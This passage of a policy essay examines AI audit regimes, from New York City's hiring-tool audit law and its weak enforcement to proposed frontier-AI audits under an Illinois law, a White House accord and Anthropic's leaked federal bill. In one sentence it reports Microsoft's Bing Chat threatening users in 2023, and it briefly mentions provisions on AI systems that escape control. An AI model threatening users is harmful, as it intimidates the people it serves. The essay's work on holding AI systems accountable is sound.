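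The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, so the study can't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because one says its recruiters give the score less weight.

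An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might not know about the law, might have put the report somewhere hard to find on its website, or might have kept a bad result private. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply, a change that wouldn't show up in a count of audits.

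Employers had a good reason not to publish their audits, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine for one violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study, reports that auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took its report down. An archived copy contained impact ratios below the four-fifths level of 0.8, but the employer may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

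This makes the published results hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, possibly most, would fall below that level. We would expect this gap if employers mainly published good results. However, the auditors were giving an impression rather than a measurement, so the tools may have been mostly fair.

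#### Whether the findings were true

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports published up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This could be consistent with the earlier figure of 9 low ratios in 386, because one audit contains many ratios. If low ratios occur independently at that rate, an audit with 20 ratios has a 38% chance of containing at least one. The later collection also covers another year of audits.

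The more serious problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had far more applicants with missing information than without it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have unknown demographics, and all of them might belong to one group, that group's selection rate lies between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

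Suppose a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.5. The reported impact ratio is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belong to the first group, its selection rate could range from 45/150 = 0.30 to 95/150 ≈ 0.63, depending on how many of them were selected, and the ratio from 0.6 to about 1.27. A reader who saw only the 0.9 could not tell how uncertain it was.

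By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The audits that employers presented as evidence of fairness often couldn't rule out bias, though neither figure shows that the tools were biased.

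Readers could learn even less from some audits. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there isn't enough data from real use, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so this audit would probably have produced good impact ratios however biased the tool was, and it would still count as a completed audit.

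An accurate audit can also miss a problem if it measures only the overall result. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined the hiring process at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires. If everyone else was male, that gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But women were shortlisted for mid-salary jobs at 0.79 times the men's rate, and for full-time jobs at 0.76 times. There were also salary gaps within 15 of the 20 sectors studied.

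An audit that compared only registrations with hires would have missed all of this. The paper's findings don't settle what caused the disparities, since men and women may have differed in experience or in the jobs they wanted, but they identify specific stages for an auditor to investigate.

#### Whether the city enforced the law

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the state's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's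 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

These are potential violations, and the department might have cleared some of them on closer inspection. But the comparison is informative because both teams looked at the same documents. The department seems to have made only one finding mostly because it hadn't looked carefully, not because nearly all employers who published were complying.

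The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of the tools. Two employment lawyers, Cunningham and Witt (2026), reported on the audit of enforcement when they covered Local Law 144 in their August advice to employers on recent developments. Better enforcement should help with employers that publish poor audits, but it will do less about those that have decided the law doesn't cover them, unless the department also asks to see how they use their tools.

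### A bad law or bad auditing?

To judge whether the failures of Local Law 144 prove that AI audits don't work, it helps to ask whether a skilled and honest auditor, working under the same law, would have prevented each one.

Auditors could not have prevented several of the failures. An auditor can't examine a tool that an employer has declared outside the law, or make an employer publish a bad result. The law didn't create a public register of audits, so employers could replace an old report with a new one at the same address. It also didn't set a minimum impact ratio or require employers to fix anything. It placed the duty on employers, although the companies that supply the tools often hold the data an auditor needs. A different law could avoid these faults.

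Other failures were the auditors' fault, and a competent auditor could have avoided them under the existing rules. The law did not require anyone to score applicants with random numbers, for example. Gerchick and colleagues also found reports in which a group's selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

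Some failures fall in between, and better rules would make them less likely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city largely let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A careful auditor can use that freedom well, but an employer can also look for one who won't. The Gujarat experiment suggests that incentives partly cause this kind of failure, since the same audit firms reported more violations when plants no longer chose and paid them.

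Local Law 144 is therefore weak evidence about what auditing could achieve under a better law, but much stronger evidence against a design in which employers decide whether they are covered, publish results that could be used against them in court, and face little risk of inspection. Nobody knows whether the law reduced discrimination. Finding out would require data on how applicants fared before and after it took effect, including at employers that never published an audit.

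The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of these faults. It requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, and the European Commission designates those platforms, so outsiders can easily check the first link. A platform whose audit isn't fully positive must respond to the auditor's recommendations and justify rejecting any of them, which somewhat strengthens the fourth link. But the platforms pay for their audits. Birhane and colleagues classify these auditors as internal, their term for any auditor under contract to the company, and warn that such auditors face conflicts of interest and may define their scope too narrowly.

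A full set of audit reports under the act would show that platforms had obeyed the duty, but not that the findings were true. A high rate of accepted recommendations would be ambiguous too, because an auditor who wants to be hired again can recommend changes the platform had already planned. Regulators could learn more by having a second team repeat a random sample of the tests each year. They could also measure whether users encountered less of the harm that each recommendation was meant to reduce, and compare the results with those from similar services that received no such recommendation.

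## Choosing an audit regime before its results are known

Governments have to decide whether to require AI audits, and of what kind, before anyone can show which kind works. Some harms will go unexamined if they wait for better evidence, but if they act early, they may write a poor design into law that is hard to change.

Which mistake is worse depends largely on how easily a government can revise its choice. Suppose it has two audit designs to choose from, each costing 3 units a year. One would prevent 10 units of harm a year and the other only 2, but nobody knows which is which. A blind choice prevents 6 units a year on average, for a net gain of 3, while an informed choice has a net gain of 7. These are the expected gains over ten years:

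| Policy | Net gain |
|---|---|
| Start now, learn which design is better after three years, and switch if necessary | 3 × 3 + 7 × 7 = 58 |
| Wait three years, learn which design is better, then start | 7 × 7 = 49 |
| Start now and never change | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Wait three years, learn nothing, then start | 7 × 3 = 21 |

Waiting is better than passing a law that nobody can change, but only if the evidence arrives. Much of the evidence about audits comes from carrying them out, so a government that waits is relying on somebody else to run audits first. Starting now is best if changing course later loses little. In this example, it remains best unless a switch loses more than 18 units, since there is only an even chance of needing one.

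### How much evidence to demand first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. And a good safety record can't rule out a new kind of disaster. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

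They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. Companies can therefore abuse a demand for evidence, but that doesn't mean everyone who demands evidence about AI is doing so.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing information. They list 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers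 and risk assessments by independent outsiders. In February 2025, they judged that the EU, China and South Korea had partly achieved the goal of outside assessments, and that Brazil, Canada, the UK and the US had not achieved it at all.

They were replying to a 2024 article by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group published a fuller case for evidence-led policy. They worry that governments will adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures if they act too early. They also want more attention to marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. This matters for audits because a chatbot that repeats instructions anyone can find online adds much less danger than one that corrects an attacker's mistakes.

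The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani's group also warns that companies have used uncertainty to block regulation, and it wants governments to generate evidence instead of waiting for it. Its proposals, nearly all of which would fit on the list of 15, include outside testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith. It also asks outside testers to disclose who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results.

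Bommasani's group and Casper's group still disagree about how much to require and of whom. Bommasani's group would "incentivize" testing before release, whereas Casper's group says governments can require outside assessments. Bommasani's group also warns against relying only on computing power or cost to decide which developers a rule covers. Casper's group accepts that these are poor measures of risk but thinks they are good enough for process rules, because a mistake would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork.

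That is true of registering a model, but less true of audits. Audits can be expensive and use scarce experts, and a bad audit can reassure people who ought to be worried. A process rule also doesn't automatically produce evidence, as New York City found when employers could decide for themselves whether its hiring law covered them. The argument for acting early is therefore strong for duties to keep records, give outsiders access and publish the findings. It is weaker for writing a particular test into a statute, and weaker still for letting an audit result automatically block a product, which would be a substantive rule.

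### Who does the auditing

Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes the range of American proposals. Some would let private "independent verification organisations" certify models, while others would create a single testing body, have a government body approve systems before release, or place assessors inside AI companies. The article warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Each kind of auditor has its own weakness:

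| Auditor | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Can expand quickly if there is demand | Wants the client to hire it again |
| Government agency | Doesn't need clients, and can have legal powers to demand access | Often lacks specialist staff, and may face political pressure |
| Industry body | Understands the technology, and members may trust it with secrets | Its members control its rules and budget |
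| Non-profit | Has no shareholders to satisfy | Depends on donors, and often on companies' goodwill for access |
| International body | Can check promises that governments make to each other | Is slow to set up, and countries can refuse to take part |

Other industries use several audit regimes. In its survey of American audit systems, *Outsider Oversight* notes that public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private parties check children's toys. The choice between public and private auditors usually also determines whether the audited company pays. Public agencies have limited staff, so they tend to inspect in response to complaints or signs of risk instead of inspecting everyone.

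Using a government auditor removes the commercial conflict of interest but doesn't guarantee good tests. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested face recognition software but didn't measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers had exposed the problem. The Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical devices that use AI. A mixed system seems better for now, in which private firms and non-profits would carry out most audits and a government agency would repeat a random sample of them. The agency would need far fewer experts than if it did every audit itself, but enough to notice when an auditor had missed something.

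### Who pays, and who checks the auditors

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $4 million in future fees from a developer, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing them by 30 percentage points. Reporting a problem would then cost the auditor $1.2 million on average. If the government repeats 10% of audits, always catches a false report, and responds by revoking a licence worth $10 million to the auditor, hiding the problem would cost $1 million on average. A purely self-interested auditor would hide it. If the government repeats 15% of audits, hiding the problem would cost $1.5 million on average, so the same auditor would report it.

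In a shared pool, developers pay into a fund, and an administrator assigns and pays the auditors. An auditor then doesn't lose future work by writing a critical report, provided the administrator doesn't favour lenient auditors. The Gujarat pollution experiment supports combining a pool with random assignment and repeated tests.

Auditor pools are harder to run for frontier AI. Only a few organisations can currently audit the most advanced models, so random assignment may mean choosing between two or three. A developer may also have good reason to object to an auditor, such as the auditor's recent security breach or relationship with a competitor. The administrator could let developers challenge an assignment for published reasons, but not choose the replacement.

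Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors and deter dishonest ones, who risk losing their licence. But if a government introduces it too early, accreditation may reward the wrong qualifications and leave too few auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes two cautious approaches. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law. California will convene working groups to develop standards, and a companion law creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an audit. Depending on how officials interpret "audit", that ban could apply to journalists and academics who test a company's systems without its consent. Requiring registration only for audits that a law demands would be safer.

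A register alone doesn't show whether auditors do good work. The Transparency Coalition notes that a single fraud can destroy an audit firm and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the firm's reputation didn't prevent that failure, and investors learned about it too late. An overseer that regularly inspects auditors' files could catch some problems earlier. It would need independent funding, because an overseer that depends on fees from a few audit firms has the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

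### Published or confidential reports

Publishing reports lets outsiders learn from them, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid finding problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about engineers who put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer can later use the document in court. If the law requires companies to keep these records, staying silent is no longer the safe choice. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to publish redacted documents and give the authorities unredacted ones, and want courts to be able to compare a developer's records with its competitors'.

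This seems like the best default for audit reports too, but it requires the authorities to keep secrets and to have staff who can understand the reports. The full version does little to protect the public if nobody at the agency reads it.

### Three current designs

Lawmakers, companies and the White House have recently combined these choices in very different ways. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require annual audits of large frontier developers from January 2028. The White House's September 2026 accord with six companies is voluntary, and its audits have barely begun. Politico published Anthropic's draft of a federal law in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's main provisions.

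| | Illinois law | White House accord | Leaked bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | A third party that the developer hires and pays | An external auditor that each company hires | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, and whom the developer may pay |
| Against what | The law's requirements, including the developer's own safety framework | Probably the company's own standards for its safety controls | Catastrophic risk, with no official standard |
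| Access | All "materials reasonably necessary" | Absent from the published commitments | Absent from press accounts of the draft |
| Consequence | A public report, and fines for breaking the law | Review by a committee of the company's board | A warning to the government about imminent risks, and possibly a court order |

#### Illinois

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law made Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as the law firm Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, so a smaller company with an equally dangerous model wouldn't need an audit.

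Each developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, but the developer sets its own thresholds for danger. The auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and the framework require. Since a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to commit to little in it.

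The law has sensible rules on independence. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The report must disclose the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. But the developer chooses the auditor every year and isn't required to rotate auditors, so the auditor still has to worry about losing the next contract.

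The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The law doesn't explicitly give auditors the right to interview staff or test models. It requires "demonstrated competence" but doesn't specify who judges it, and it refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which don't yet exist for frontier AI.

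The weakest part is how the report is handled. It goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must describe and justify its redactions where it safely can, but the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get only the redacted version, even if they ask for more. They may have trouble telling whether the developer removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Requiring the auditor to send the full report to the state would fix this without making any secrets public.

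Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that. The fines may still matter if a violation damages the company's reputation, but they are unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing an important model early.

#### The White House accord

The accord has a much faster schedule than the Illinois law, with only three months between the signing and the deadline for hiring auditors, but it is also much weaker. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", while a Free Press Journal headline calls it "morally binding". In practice, a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

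Under the published commitments that Stan reports, each company has to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, but the minimum standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January. The auditor may therefore start before there are standards to audit against. That could be useful if the auditor helps to identify gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who helped to write the standards shouldn't be the only one to judge them. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

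The published commitments don't specify what qualifications auditors need, how much access they must get, when they must finish or whether the results must be published. Six companies could therefore keep their promise by hiring six auditors who do very different work. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board asked every auditor to answer the same few questions and publish the answers, the accord would become a reasonable pilot for a later law.

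#### Anthropic's leaked bill

The draft's best feature is that evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. The Illinois law gives auditors no comparable duty to warn the state. Like the Illinois law, the draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

Critics object most to how easily someone could become an evaluator. The journalist Shakeel Hashim explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The rival FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, includes both standards and licensing. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicts that without licensing, auditors will compete to offer the "least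 bothersome" audits at the lowest price. Gujarat's experience makes this prediction plausible, but also suggests that licensing alone wouldn't be enough.

The draft also makes it hard to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court wouldn't defer to the department or to the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

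One reasonable argument for involving a court is that a government could otherwise block a company's model for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself from an executive branch that had targeted it. But a court could guard against such abuse while still giving weight to an independent evaluator's findings. Under the bill as written, even if an evaluator discovered a serious danger, the government would have to prove it again from the beginning.

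An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Even Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and AI systems that escape control. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws, and suggested future proposals would address some of the other objections.

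### Keeping the design correctable

None of these designs has a record yet, so it matters a lot how easily a government can change each one. It could try a design on some companies before extending it to all of them. Volunteers are a poor choice for measuring effects, because they are probably more careful than other companies. For hiring tools, a city with 600 covered employers could choose 200 at random to start each year. All of them would have an audit within three years, and those still waiting would serve as a comparison group. This would also spread out the work while there are few auditors. Employers that expect an audit next year may fix their tools early, so the comparison would probably understate the benefit.

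There are too few frontier developers for this, but states can learn from each other. Illinois is requiring audits before anyone has settled the standards, while California and Virginia are working on standards or licensing first. Many of the same developers are involved, so these aren't separate experiments, but they could still show, for example, whether developers struggle to find competent auditors in Illinois. According to Hashim, both the leaked bill and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI. If Congress does that, it should at least keep the state audit reports and collect the same information nationally.

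Governments can also introduce duties in stages. In Illinois, developers have to report serious incidents from January 2027, a year before the audits start. This leaves time to prepare and provides some data from before the audits. However, the law defines serious incidents so narrowly that hardly any may qualify. Suppose developers report four in 2027 and two in 2028. Even if the audits had no effect, at least four of the six would fall in 2027 by chance 34% of the time. The state would learn more from more common outcomes, such as how many promised safety tests developers missed and how long they took to fix the problems that auditors found.

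Somebody has to collect this information from the start, because companies may not be able to reconstruct it later. For each audit, a regulator could record:

- when it began and ended, and what it cost
- what access the auditor asked for and didn't get
- which findings a second team repeated, and whether it agreed
- what the company changed, and by when

A review date gives lawmakers a set time to use the data. From January 2029, the Illinois agency must report yearly and include any changes to the law it recommends. That is a good start, but the first report can draw on at most one year of audits, and the law doesn't require the agency to assess whether the audits work. The legislature could add that duty now, while there is still time to plan the measurements.

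Some laws go further and expire unless lawmakers renew them. This forces a decision, but it lets a company that opposes audits end them by delaying the vote. A better design would keep the audit requirement in force and let only the detailed criteria expire. The statute would fix the parts that companies have most reason to weaken, such as independence, access and publication, and an agency would update the criteria after public consultation. Under the leaked bill, by contrast, only Congress could strengthen the standards. An agency that can change the criteria could abuse that power or come under the companies' influence, so it should publish its reasons and allow appeals.

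Lawmakers can make it more likely that an audit regime will be revised by agreeing in advance what evidence will trigger a change. Bommasani's group recommends such rules and compares them to those in climate and disaster policy. For example, a law could let developers choose their own auditors at first, while a second team rechecks 40 randomly chosen findings each year. If the second team contradicts five or more, the regulator starts assigning the auditors. This would happen in about 5% of years if auditors were wrong 5% of the time, and in about 92% of years if they were wrong 20% of the time. Developers who trust their auditors and critics who don't could both accept such a rule, because each side would expect the results to support its view.
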